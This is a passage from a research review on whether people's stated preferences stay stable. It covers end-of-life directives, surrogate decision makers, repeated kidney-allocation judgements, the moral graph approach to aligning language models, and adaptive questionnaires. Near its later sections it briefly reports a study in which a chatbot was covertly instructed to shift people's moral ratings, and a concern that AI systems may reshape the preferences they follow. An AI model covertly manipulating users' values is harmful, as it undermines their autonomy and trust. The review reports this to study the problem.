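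Every 18 months from 2007 to 2011, the researchers asked members whether they had been through a life event, such as a change in their health or the death of someone close. They asked those who had whether their views about the end of life had changed. In every round, between 96.8% and 98.1% said their views had stayed the same or become stronger.

This is a much weaker test than asking the original questions again. Writers in the essay experiment described by Nisbett and Wilson reported their new opinion as the one they had always held, and people whose wishes shifted gradually over six years could easily do the same. Van Wijmen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overestimate stability. Each figure also covers only 18 months, so the share of people who wavered at some point during the study could be several times higher than the share in any one round.

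Members of a right-to-die association changed their directives more often than they reported changing their preferences. In each round, between 6.3% and 10.1% of members who had experienced a life event had altered their directive or written a new one, while under 2% said their preferences had changed. Some may have been making earlier wishes more precise, and the association had issued new versions of its forms.

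The study's participants belonged to an association with firm views on death, while only 7% of Dutch people had an advance directive. The result suggests that people with long-held convictions about dying believe their convictions haven't changed. It is little guide to the views of patients who are first asked in hospital, and the study had no data on the last weeks of life. Van Wijmen and colleagues cite another study in which 37% of patients changed their instructions about resuscitation near the end of life.

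### Six months in London

*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* (Etkind, Lovell and colleagues, 2020) reports on much frailer people, who were asked the same questions repeatedly. The 82 participants in south London had a median age of 84 and had recently been acutely ill. They rated the importance of six goals from 0 to 4 at the start, after 12 weeks and after 24 weeks. The researchers counted a goal as important if it scored at least 3, and a rating as stable if it never moved by more than one point.

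| Goal | Rated important, across the three rounds | Stable rating |
|---|---|---|
| Extend life | 32–43% | 61% |
| Improve quality of life | 75–81% | 80% |
| Stay out of hospital | 78–82% | 81% |
| Support those close to me | 68–77% | 82% |
| Remain independent | 79–86% | 86% |
| Be comfortable | 82–89% | 86% |

Nearly everybody shares the five steadier goals. Someone who always rates comfort at 3 or 4 counts as stable under this definition, even if they choose between the two carelessly. Answers about extending life tended towards the two ends of the scale, so a change of mind was more likely to show. Unfortunately, a doctor deciding whether to ventilate a patient learns much more from the answer about extending life than from the answer about comfort.

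People were far less consistent when they had to choose between the goals. When asked which mattered most, 82% changed their answer at least once, and the top choice changed between consecutive rounds 66% of the time. Picking at random from six goals would have changed it 83% of the time. The participants probably still cared about all of the goals, but their top choice in February was a poor predictor of the one they made in May.

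Seventeen participants also gave longer interviews. When their preferences changed, it was usually because they had come to see their health differently. Good care at home, bad experiences in hospital and family support all made preferences steadier. Some people expected their wishes to stay the same but changed them in the questionnaire, and others expected a change that their answers didn't show.

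### Whether broad goals last better than treatment choices

Murali and colleagues found no difference in how often patients' goals and treatment preferences changed, although they were comparing different studies that used different questions. In one trial they cite, patients who changed their goals also tended to change their minds about a mechanical heart pump. Interviewers therefore may not be able to record only a patient's goal and let doctors work out the treatments, because the goal may change too.

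Few researchers have measured general goals of care over time. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) covers 39 studies of older people, which used 48 measures of preference. Of these, 26 concerned specific treatments and only 4 concerned general goals.

A Swedish study offers some evidence that people's reasons last longer than their choices. In *Same, same, but different?*, Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021) gave 52 people, most of them retired and in good health, a deck of 37 cards with statements such as "To be free of pain". Participants ranked the ten that mattered most to them, and did so again 5.5 to 12 months later. The median participant kept 60% of the original ten, compared with about 27% expected by chance.

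Participants could also write their own cards. One participant ranked "To have my teddy bear with me" first at the first interview and a right to euthanasia first at the second. But when the researchers compared what 12 of the participants said while sorting, their reasoning appeared steadier than their rankings. Someone could drop a card and still give the same account of what mattered, or keep a card for a new reason.

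Sudore and Fried note that patients' reasons, such as wanting to keep their dignity, are often too general to decide a particular treatment. Specific instructions, even clear and stable ones, can fail because the patient had a different situation in mind. For example, a patient with lung cancer may refuse a ventilator to avoid a slow death on a machine, and then have acute heart failure that a short spell on a ventilator could reverse.

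For the same reason, questions can make consistent answers look contradictory. In the Swiss survey, 94.6% of respondents would forgo life-prolonging measures if they had no realistic hope of recovering their capacity, yet 63.3% wanted resuscitation. Both answers could follow from a single goal of being kept alive only if recovery is likely, because the resuscitation question asked about people's current health, which most of them rated as good or better. Meier and colleagues instead treat the answers as an inconsistency that might confuse relatives.

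### Projection bias

Healthy people have to imagine being ill, and they tend to assume that their present wishes will persist when their circumstances change. This tendency is called projection bias. Murali and colleagues use it to help explain why recorded wishes go out of date, citing Loewenstein's *Projection Bias in Medical Decision Making* (2005).

In *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers' Food Preferences*, de-Magistris and Gracia (2016) held auctions in which people bid real money for cheese. Hungry bidders offered more than full ones, even for cheese they would receive when they were full. Present hunger had a similar effect in the Amsterdam snack experiment. Someone with projection bias may care about the future as much as the present but misjudge what they will want then, which differs from giving extra weight to immediate pleasure.

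Economists describe the bias with a number, α, between 0 (no bias) and 1 (complete bias):

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value as judged in the present state

Suppose a treatment would save a woman's life but leave her unable to go out alone. While healthy, she values that life at 10 points out of 100. Once ill and used to it, she would value it at 60. If α is 0.6, she predicts that she will value it at 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30. If the treatment's burdens take away 40 points, she refuses it in her directive but would accept it if asked when the time came.

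Sudore and Fried report that people often can't imagine coping with a disability and say they would refuse aggressive treatment, but once disabled are often willing to accept even invasive treatments with limited benefits. Other patients shift toward giving up a longer life for comfort. Random slips and new information can also change answers, so a changed answer alone is not evidence of projection bias. Projection bias is an error in predicting what one will want, so researchers can test for it only by comparing people's predictions with what they want once they are in that situation.

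Waiting until the illness arrives may also not remove the problem. In *Attitudes to earlier advance care planning* (2026), an interview study in British general practice, people recognised that they might later change their minds but still thought it easier to decide while well. One patient's daughter said that in a crisis everyone is frightened. Someone asked during a night of breathlessness may judge the months ahead by that night, just as a healthy person judges the future by their present health.

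### Planning as preparation, and the relative's guess

Murali and colleagues conclude that planning should prepare patients and families to make decisions as they arise, instead of relying on wishes recorded earlier. Sudore and Fried had argued for this in 2010, proposing that the patient choose a surrogate, talk about values repeatedly as the illness develops, and say how much leeway the surrogate should have. A written directive is then one piece of information among several.

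The results of the older approach make preparation more attractive. *Reimagining and rebranding advance care planning*, a 2024 article by Malhotra, reports that in trials, planning brought care into line with patients' wishes only when the patients were close to death. But the evidence for preparation is limited. Sudore and Fried left it to later research to establish whether their steps improve decisions.

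When patients can't speak for themselves, a surrogate has to guess what they would want. Researchers test these guesses by separately giving a patient and a surrogate the same imaginary scenario. In one, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, is unlikely to wake and depends on a breathing machine. The patient says whether doctors should try to restart the heart if it stops, and the surrogate predicts the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers (2006)* pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs and found that surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment preferences with them.

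Part of the shortfall comes from patients' own inconsistency. If patients would repeat 80% of their yes-or-no answers, and their inconsistencies are random, even someone who knew their true preferences would match only 89% of their answers. Percentage agreement can also overstate surrogates' accuracy when nearly everyone wants the same thing. A stroke study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), found 96% agreement about a clot-dissolving drug. Because 97.5% of the patients wanted it and surrogates predicted "yes" equally often, chance alone would have produced about 95% agreement. Kappa, which adjusts for chance, was only 0.18.

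Knowing a person well may add surprisingly little to the accuracy of predicting their wishes. Shalowitz and colleagues tried a rule that ignored the individual and predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. In the Swiss data, partners correctly predicted each other's answer about life-prolonging measures 81.3% of the time, but assuming that everyone would forgo them would have been right about 95% of the time.

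Over 80% of Meier and colleagues' 667 respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share of exactly correct answers ranged from 35% to 81% across the questions. 41.8% were wrong about even the general direction of their partner's view on whether choosing the place of death was important.

The finding that earlier discussion doesn't help has exceptions. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) lists studies in which surrogates agreed with patients a median of 71% of the time. In one from 1994, surrogates were considerably more accurate if they and the patient had talked beforehand. In another, from 1997, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher predicted the patient's wishes better than those who didn't. A single conversation that skips the relevant treatments probably won't help much.

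An old directive may still be a better guide than a relative. In most of the studies that Auriemma and colleagues reviewed, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. That is slightly above the surrogates' 68% accuracy, but the questions and patients differed too much for a proper comparison. A doctor can also consult both the directive and a relative, who can notice if the situation is not the one the patient had in mind.

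Early conversations may help relatives even when they don't make them better at predicting what the patient wants. Wendler and Rid reviewed 40 studies with 2,854 surrogates and found that many suffered distress for months or even years after deciding for someone else, HealthDay reported in 2011. According to Sudore and Fried, surrogates find decisions harder when they have no sense of what the patient wanted, and feel guilty when they can't carry out a wish they do know, such as dying at home. Sudore and Fried therefore suggest asking patients whether relatives may depart from their stated wishes, and which decisions nobody should ever change.

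## Asking people for moral judgments: who should get a kidney

When patients change their minds about treatment, it is often because their health has changed since they were last asked. In a made-up case about strangers, the strangers stay the same, so if someone answers differently a few days later, the difference comes from the person answering or from how the question looked that day.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how steady moral judgements are by repeatedly asking members of the public which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Researchers have proposed training AI systems on judgements like these, so that software for allocating kidneys reflects what people think is fair, but they usually collect the judgements only once.

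### Sixty pairs of patients

The study described each patient by eight features. These are two of the pairs that participants saw repeatedly:

| Feature | First pair: A | First pair: B | Second pair: A | Second pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours after transplant | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
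| Alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Past violent crimes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Morbidly obese | Normal | Normal | Underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 10% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

In the first pair, patient A is ahead only on years of life gained. In the second, each patient is ahead on four features. The researchers repeated six pairs: two lopsided ones, two split four against four, and two in which the patients differed on only four features, with two favouring each patient. Each repeated pair appeared twice in every session. The order of the features and the side on which each patient appeared changed at random, to make pairs harder to recognise.

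Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, with an average of about 45 hours between sessions. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, in which one of the patients would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney. The analysis covers only the 404 of these who completed at least three of the five sessions, including 132 who completed all five. People who come back for a third session are probably more careful than those who drop out, so the results may understate how often an ordinary respondent would waver.

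### How often the answers changed

Response stability is the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a repeated pair. Someone who saw a pair ten times and picked patient B in eight of them has a response stability of 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on the lopsided pairs.

Those percentages understate how inconsistent people were, because the "usual" answer is whichever one the person gave more often. Someone who tossed a coin for all ten answers would score about 0.62 on average, which would look like departing from their usual answer only 38% of the time. If everyone were equally inconsistent, a 20% rate would mean that two answers to the same pair matched about 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a 6% rate would mean 89%. Abdel Haq and colleagues found that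 answers matched 74% of the time when they repeated their choices between life stories.

People can also change the rule behind their answers. To check for this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. Model stability is how often the models from two sessions predict the same choice for new pairs of patients, corrected for chance as in kappa. Suppose a woman decides mostly by years of life gained on Monday and mostly by number of children on Thursday. Her two models might predict the same choice in 7,500 of 10,000 random pairs. If chance alone would produce 5,000 matches, her model stability is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.5.

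People with steady answers usually had steady models too (the correlation was 0.65), but not always. Someone with a fixed rule may waver over a pair that the rule scores as nearly equal, and someone whose rule has shifted may still give the same answer when one patient scores much higher than the other. When the researchers split participants at the median on each measure, 147 were steady on both and 153 were unsteady on both. Another 49 had steady answers but shifting models, and 55 had the reverse.

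Low model stability is weaker evidence that a person changed their rule than it may seem. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so random slips would make two models of the same person differ somewhat even if their rule never changed. The researchers also added up each person's scores across successive sessions, which would make people who completed fewer sessions look less stable unless the researchers adjusted for the number of sessions.

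People wavered more when a pair was close by their own standards, when they used more features, and when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than random noise. The link with close pairs can't establish that, though. Their measure of closeness comes from a standard model of choice:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = the sum, over all features, of weight × (A's value − B's value)

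Here P(A) is the chance that the person chooses patient A. The person picks A 88% of the time if A is 2 points ahead, but only 62% of the time if A is half a point ahead. The weights are the same in both cases, so people who follow a fixed rule with some random error would also waver more over close pairs.

Unsteady people were harder to predict. The researchers trained small neural networks on 80% of a person's answers and tested them on the rest. One kind of network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. With GPT-2, an old language model that they trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points, although it made more errors about every group. The paper reports these gaps as "5-16%", but they are percentage points, so the proportional increase in errors can be much larger. Networks trained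 on the first session alone had error rates of roughly 14% for the steadiest group and 24% for the least steady.

Some of the gap is unavoidable, because a person's own inconsistency limits how accurately their choices can be predicted. But in three of four tests, errors for the least steady group also grew as the questions got further from the session used for training. A constant rate of random slips would not cause that, so some of these people probably changed how they chose or became more careless.

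### How people described their own rules

After the fifth session, participants scored and ranked the eight features by how much each had influenced them, and could describe their strategy in words. The researchers compared these accounts with the weights estimated from participants' choices. Surprisingly, the people with the steadiest answers gave scores furthest from their estimated weights. Their choices depended on very few features, but they reported that more mattered. The difference between groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the rankings and written descriptions showed no clear difference.

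This doesn't prove that people exaggerate how much they consider. Someone who decides by years of life and considers drinking only to break a tie would truthfully list both factors, but the fitted model would give drinking almost no weight.

The fitted rule can also have the wrong form. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about similar choices and asked for their reasons. Ten used thresholds or otherwise gave a feature more weight at some levels than at others. For example, a person who ignores drinking below a certain level has a clear rule that a simple weighted sum will get wrong. When the self-report and the fitted rule disagree, either could be less accurate.

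### Noise or a change of mind

Four of the 20 people in the interview study changed an opinion during the conversation. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their decision. An interviewer can ask these people what changed, which isn't possible for someone who has only a list of their choices.

Suppose two people favour the patient with more children on Monday, then switch to the patient with no criminal record on Friday. One has spent the week thinking about whether past crimes should count. The other is tired and goes by whichever feature appears first. An AI system that learns from them should probably adopt the first person's new answer and ignore the second's, but their recorded answers are identical.

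Keswani and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their data. People with steady answers relied on fewer features in later sessions. A system should follow their earlier answers, which took more into account, if they were getting tired, but their later ones if they were working out what mattered to them. People who kept using many features and kept changing their answers may have had no settled view yet, in which case someone should ask them more questions. Or they may have wanted to weigh each case afresh, and might like to see where they had contradicted themselves.

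Engineers have methods for both situations. Some methods give recent choices more weight, and others treat odd answers as noise. But to choose the right one, engineers need to know why the person's answers changed.

Response stability leaves out some evidence in the records, such as the order of a person's answers. Someone who answers A, A, A, B, B, B and someone who answers A, B, A, B, A, B both score 0.5, although the first looks like a switch and the second looks like guessing. The score also combines changes within a session with changes between sessions. Each repeated pair came up twice in a session, and few people reconsider their morals within 22 minutes, so changes within a session give a rough estimate of the noise to compare with changes over several days. However, even a clean switch between sessions would not show whether the person had reconsidered the first answer or stopped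 paying attention.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) want researchers to run more checks before they treat an answer as a preference. They focus on people who rate chatbots' replies, because companies train language models on those ratings. Some raters have no view and answer because the task requires it, some form a view on the spot, and some read a word such as "helpful" differently from everyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating items, rewording them and changing their order to separate such answers from genuine preferences. When they removed the least consistent raters from a set of judgements about harm, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

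Removing inconsistent raters risks losing thoughtful people who have changed their minds. Ghafouri and colleagues also look at whether a person's answer stays the same when the question is reworded, fits their related attitudes and predicts their behaviour. Someone who has sincerely changed their mind could pass those tests soon after, while someone who was guessing probably wouldn't.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that contact with AI systems may change people's preferences. A system that always follows people's latest answers could therefore end up following preferences that it had produced itself.

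### Asking for the values behind a judgement

The kidney researchers conclude that anyone collecting moral judgements needs people's reasons as well as their choices. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had already tried a method built on reasons. They wanted a language model to follow values that the public endorses, and they interviewed people to collect those values.

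They define a value narrowly, as something a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about beyond its use in making that choice. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend needs one that is open and wants one that is intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects what the person cherishes about the friendship. A slogan such as "pro-choice" doesn't count, because it doesn't describe what the person pays attention to.

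The researchers recruited 500 people who were representative of Americans in age, sex and politics. The interviewer was a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and the third from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. The process then went as follows:

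1. The chatbot asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.
2. If the participant answered with a rule or a slogan, it asked what good the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. Each time, it asked what that person pays attention to.
3. It wrote a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend to. The participant could ask for changes. If someone else had already produced nearly the same card, the participant saw that one instead and said how well it fitted.
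4. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person in the story had become wiser.

In one story, a parent who wants to instil discipline comes to think that sparking a child's curiosity is a better way to reach the same goal, a sense of achievement. If most readers of a story agreed that its character had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the character's old value to the new one. The resulting map, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. Each arrow applies to a particular context, such as advising someone in distress.

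Klingefjord and colleagues found the leading values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D also gets some credit for A's win over B. For the abortion question, they looked at 60 conversations with people who said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value among them, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. They take this result, which covers only one value from one question, as a sign that the method brings out relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance.

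People's reasons can reveal a change of mind that their choices alone would not show. In the one interview the researchers published in full, a Christian participant called abortion murder, then described a time when they had thought they were pregnant and would have chosen an abortion. They said their faith had since matured and they were no longer pro-choice. As Nisbett and Wilson showed, people can be wrong about why they changed, but this account at least distinguishes a change of conviction from a slip.

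### What participants endorsed

Of the 500 participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed people their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was in a fair position. An appendix instead describes the 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. That is a much stronger claim, because people can accept losing a fair vote without agreeing with the winning value.

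The Christian participant's interview also shows how a person can end up with a card that doesn't quite fit their views. The chatbot's card said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users. But the project's goal was a single model that would work for Republicans and Democrats alike, according to *OpenAI x DFT*, a report by the Meaning Alignment Institute, the organisation behind the graph. The participant objected again, then said yes, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked them and ended the interview without offering to add that condition.

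The values may also be too general to settle a hard case. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants some cards from the question they had picked and some from the other two, and asked which ones it would be wise to apply. People chose cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and from the other questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers see this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. But if a card about a riot suits a question about homework just as well, it may not help much with either. Sudore and Fried had the same difficulty with patients' reasons, which were often too broad to decide on a treatment. A surgeon can't use a value such as caring for those who depend on you to work out how many children outweigh five extra years of life.

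### What later work has tested

Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed each person once and measured endorsement straight afterwards. They did not check whether the same person would produce the same card a week later, or whether the cards predict what people choose. The method has therefore passed only one of the three tests of an upfront answer, endorsement, and only at the moment when people were most likely to agree. A good follow-up would be to repeat the kidney pairs, interview the people whose answers changed, and see whether their stated reasons predict which changes last.

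The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a "yes" could reflect the quality of the writing. A study could check this by showing half the readers the reverse story, in which a parent gives up on curiosity and turns to discipline.

A later experiment suggests the worry is reasonable. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating on a nine-point scale fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness,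 the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings barely moved for acts they had discussed only neutrally with another chatbot. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they hadn't noticed the persuasion.

The size of those shifts is uncertain. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings also tend to move that way when people just answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Their chatbot was also trying to persuade people, while the moral graph's interviewer was told to ask questions. The stories in the moral graph are closer to persuasion than the interviews are. In the institute's own survey, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. The interview may have helped them find a value they already held or build a new one, and a survey taken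 on the same day can't show which.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether people prefer a model trained on the graph to one trained in the usual way. A funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors back research projects, promised a dataset, a trained model and a paper in roughly four to six months. The institute released a small model, *WiseLLama-8B*, but trained it on synthetic conversations about values. Users liking its replies would not show whether the 500 Americans would recognise their own values in them.

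## Adaptive questionnaires in market research and economics

Participants in the kidney study answered 60 questions a session, which was still few for estimating how much weight each person gave to eight features. Companies want similar estimates from people who will spend only a few minutes answering. An adaptive questionnaire uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question, so it should need fewer questions. Some recommender systems use much the same method to choose which films or artists to ask a new user about.

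### How conjoint analysis works

Conjoint analysis uses a person's choices between complete products to estimate how much each feature matters to them. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) gives an example from the redesign of Polaroid's I-Zone camera. Respondents saw several cameras side by side that differed in price ($24.99 or $34.99), whether the picture came out automatically or by hand, whether the owner could change the cover, and a few other features. They clicked on the camera they would buy, or on an option to buy none.

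The analyst gives each version of each feature a number, called a partworth, and adds up the partworths to get a total for each camera. The higher the total, the more likely the person is to choose that camera:

P(camera j) = exp(total for j) / (sum of exp(total) over all the cameras shown)

For two cameras, this formula is the same one the kidney researchers used. Suppose that automatic removal is worth 1.5 points to a buyer and a $10 discount is worth 1 point. If an automatic camera costs $34.99 and an otherwise identical manual one costs $24.99, the automatic camera scores half a point higher and the buyer picks it about 62% of the time. At these values, the buyer would pay about $15 extra for automatic removal.

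A company can then estimate the demand for a camera it hasn't built yet. Supporters of the method argue that choosing a product is closer to shopping than rating one is. The choices are still stated preferences, though, since nobody has to buy the camera.

A product with several features can have too many combinations to ask about each one. Toubia and his colleagues helped a business school redesign its executive programmes, which had eight features with three or four versions each. That makes 11,664 possible programmes, but pretests suggested that executives could comfortably answer only 12 questions.

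### Choosing the most informative question

An adaptive questionnaire needs a list of possible preference profiles, each describing everything that a certain kind of person wants. It also needs an estimate of how likely each kind of person is to give each answer. The procedure is then:

1. Give each profile a starting probability, using data on earlier respondents or treating all profiles as equally likely.
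2. For every available question, calculate how much uncertainty would remain, on average, after the answer.
3. Ask the question that would leave the least.
4. Update the probabilities and repeat, until the questions run out or one profile is likely enough.

The update follows Bayes' rule:

P(profile | answer) = P(answer | profile) × P(profile) / P(answer)

Entropy measures the uncertainty. If p is the probability of each profile, then

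entropy = −(sum over all profiles of p × log₂ p)

Entropy is zero when one profile is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

information gain = entropy now − (sum over answers of P(answer) × entropy after that answer)

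Suppose a booking agent thinks a traveller is equally likely to care most about a short journey, price, refunds or legroom. The entropy is 2 bits. If the agent asks whether the traveller's top priority is one of the first two, either answer, yes or no, leaves two equally likely priorities. The remaining entropy is 1 bit, so the question yields 1 bit of information.

If the agent asks "A?" instead, a yes identifies the profile. But three times in four the answer is no, which leaves three profiles and 1.58 bits of entropy. On average 1.19 bits remain, so the question reduces entropy by only 0.81 bits.

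More information doesn't always lead to a better decision. For example, an agent might have to choose between a nonstop flight that suits only A and a cheaper, roomier, refundable one that suits everybody else. If it asks nothing, it should book the second flight, which is right 75% of the time. Asking "A?" raises that to 100%, but asking "A or B?" leaves it at 75%, because after a yes either flight has an even chance of being wrong.

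The value of information captures this difference:

value of information = average result if you decide after the answer − result if you decide now

| | "A or B?" | "A?" |
|---|---|---|
| Information if every answer is correct | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Information if 10% of answers are wrong | 0.53 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Right flight if every answer is correct | 75% | 100% |
| Right flight if 10% of answers are wrong | 75% | 90% |

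Asking "A or B?" could still help later, since the answers to that and "A or C?" together identify the profile exactly. But an agent with time for only one question should ask about A.

The table also shows that "A or B?" loses nearly half its information when one answer in ten is wrong at random. After a yes, A and B each have a probability of 45%, C and D each have 5%, and 1.47 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty remain.

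In the methods below, researchers mostly chose questions for the information they provide rather than for their value to a decision. That makes sense for a survey that has to serve many later purposes, but an assistant with a single decision to make could waste questions on details about the person that would not change what it does.

### Simulated shoppers and real executives

Toubia and his colleagues represent possible shoppers as points in a space with one axis for each partworth. Each choice rules out the shoppers who would have chosen differently. The next question then cuts through the middle of the remaining region, across its longest side, so that each answer is about equally likely. When answers contain no errors and all the remaining points are equally likely, this is the same as asking the question with the greatest information gain.

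They tested the method on simulated shoppers, whose true partworths they knew. Each shopper answered 16 questions, with four products in each. The researchers compared adaptive questions with random ones, with a standard fixed set, and with a set customised to the average answers in a simulated pretest. They then used the estimated partworths to predict each shopper's favourite among new products. These are the shares of correct predictions:

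| Simulated shoppers | Adaptive | Random | Fixed | Customised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers, similar tastes | 76% | 75% | 67% | 61% |
| Accurate answers, varied tastes | 63% | 63% | 59% | 63% |
| Noisy answers, similar tastes | 42% | 42% | 44% | 42% |
| Noisy answers, varied tastes | 53% | 54% | 54% | 55% |

Adaptive questions clearly beat the fixed set when answers were accurate, but they did little better than random questions. When answers were noisy, they had no advantage, because the method treats each answer as correct when it picks the next question.

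The gap between adaptive and random questions is small largely because of how the researchers estimated the partworths. The figures in the table come from hierarchical Bayes, a statistical method that uses everyone's answers to fill in what one person's answers leave open. Good questions matter more when there are no answers from other people to draw on. For shoppers with accurate answers and similar tastes, estimates based only on each shopper's own answers were right 70% of the time with adaptive questions and 63% with random ones.

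The executive programmes provided a test with 354 real respondents, but the school could use only one kind of questionnaire, so the test couldn't show whether random questions would have done as well. Among those who started the choice questions, 95% finished. The estimated partworths reproduced all of their answers under one estimation method and 94% under another. This is little evidence of accuracy, because the partworths were estimated from those same answers, and the first method always fits perfectly if the answers don't contradict each other.

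On average, the real respondents' accuracy fell between that of the accurate and the noisy simulated shoppers. The school later added a flexible format to its programmes. A stronger test would have compared people's answers with the programmes they later enrolled in.

### Ten questions about risk

Economists have used a similar approach to measure how people feel about losing money. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, introduced a method called Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation, or DOSE. Each question offers a choice between a coin toss and a sure amount, which may be zero. The method assumes that people value money like this:

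- value of winning x dollars = x^ρ
- value of losing x dollars = −λ × x^ρ

λ measures how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size, and ρ controls how quickly extra money loses its appeal. For example, if ρ is 1, someone with a λ of 2 turns down a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $4, because the $4 loss counts as much as an $8 gain. Someone with a λ of 1 accepts it. DOSE starts with every combination of these numbers equally likely and picks each question by expected information gain.

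DOSE also estimates how consistently a person chooses, so a surprising answer shifts its estimates of their preferences less if their choices are inconsistent.

Chapman and colleagues first tested DOSE on data from two earlier experiments, in which 120 students had each answered 140 questions of this kind. The researchers let DOSE choose the order of the questions and fed it the students' answers. After 20 questions, its estimates were on average 12% away from those based on all 140, compared with 21% to 22% for questions in random order. About 50 random questions were as informative as 20 chosen by DOSE.

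The researchers then simulated 10,000 people and compared DOSE with the price list, a standard method in which people see a lottery beside a column of rising guaranteed amounts and mark where they would switch from the lottery to the money. DOSE's estimates were off by 21% on average after 10 questions and by 15% after 20, while price list estimates were off by 36% or 37%. The simulated people followed the formula that DOSE assumes, which favours DOSE, but Chapman and colleagues report a similar advantage when DOSE used the wrong formula to choose its questions.

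A 2015 survey of 2,000 Americans used DOSE to ask ten questions about risk and ten about waiting for money. Six months later, 1,465 of them answered again. DOSE's estimates of attitudes to risk and waiting were more stable than those from price lists. Estimates from price lists were least stable for people who chose inconsistently, while DOSE's were about equally stable for everyone. Some apparent changes of mind between surveys are therefore caused by the questionnaire. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, a later version of the work, reports that the method was also faster.

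DOSE gave a median λ of 0.98 for the American public in the survey, but 1.99 for students and other laboratory participants. Slightly more than half of Americans weighed losses less heavily than gains, whereas economists usually report that most people dislike losses much more than they like gains, with a typical λ of about 2. Weighing losses less heavily was more common among people with low scores on a test of reasoning. Excluding people who seemed to rush made little difference to the results.

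Price lists would have hidden some of this. In a similar survey, they gave no usable estimate of loss aversion for 37% of participants, because those people's answers contradicted each other. Results from only the people who answer consistently can be misleading about everyone else. The lists gave usable estimates for 70% of people in the top quarter on the reasoning test and only 50% in the bottom quarter.

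### Five questions for a new user

Engineers call it a cold start when a system has to serve someone it has no data on. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive questioning to this problem in AI assistants. For example, a physical therapist and a patient might both ask how to treat back pain. The therapist may want clinical detail and the patient may want plain instructions, but neither is likely to say so.

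Their method, CAPE, first learns from complete profiles which preferences go together. It then asks a new user five of 15 possible questions, each about one feature of the reply, such as humour or technical detail. In one example, a user who strongly rejects a conversational tone is next asked about formal definitions, while a user who wants one is asked about humour. After five answers, CAPE predicts all the user's preferences, including those it never asked about, and a language model writes a reply to match.

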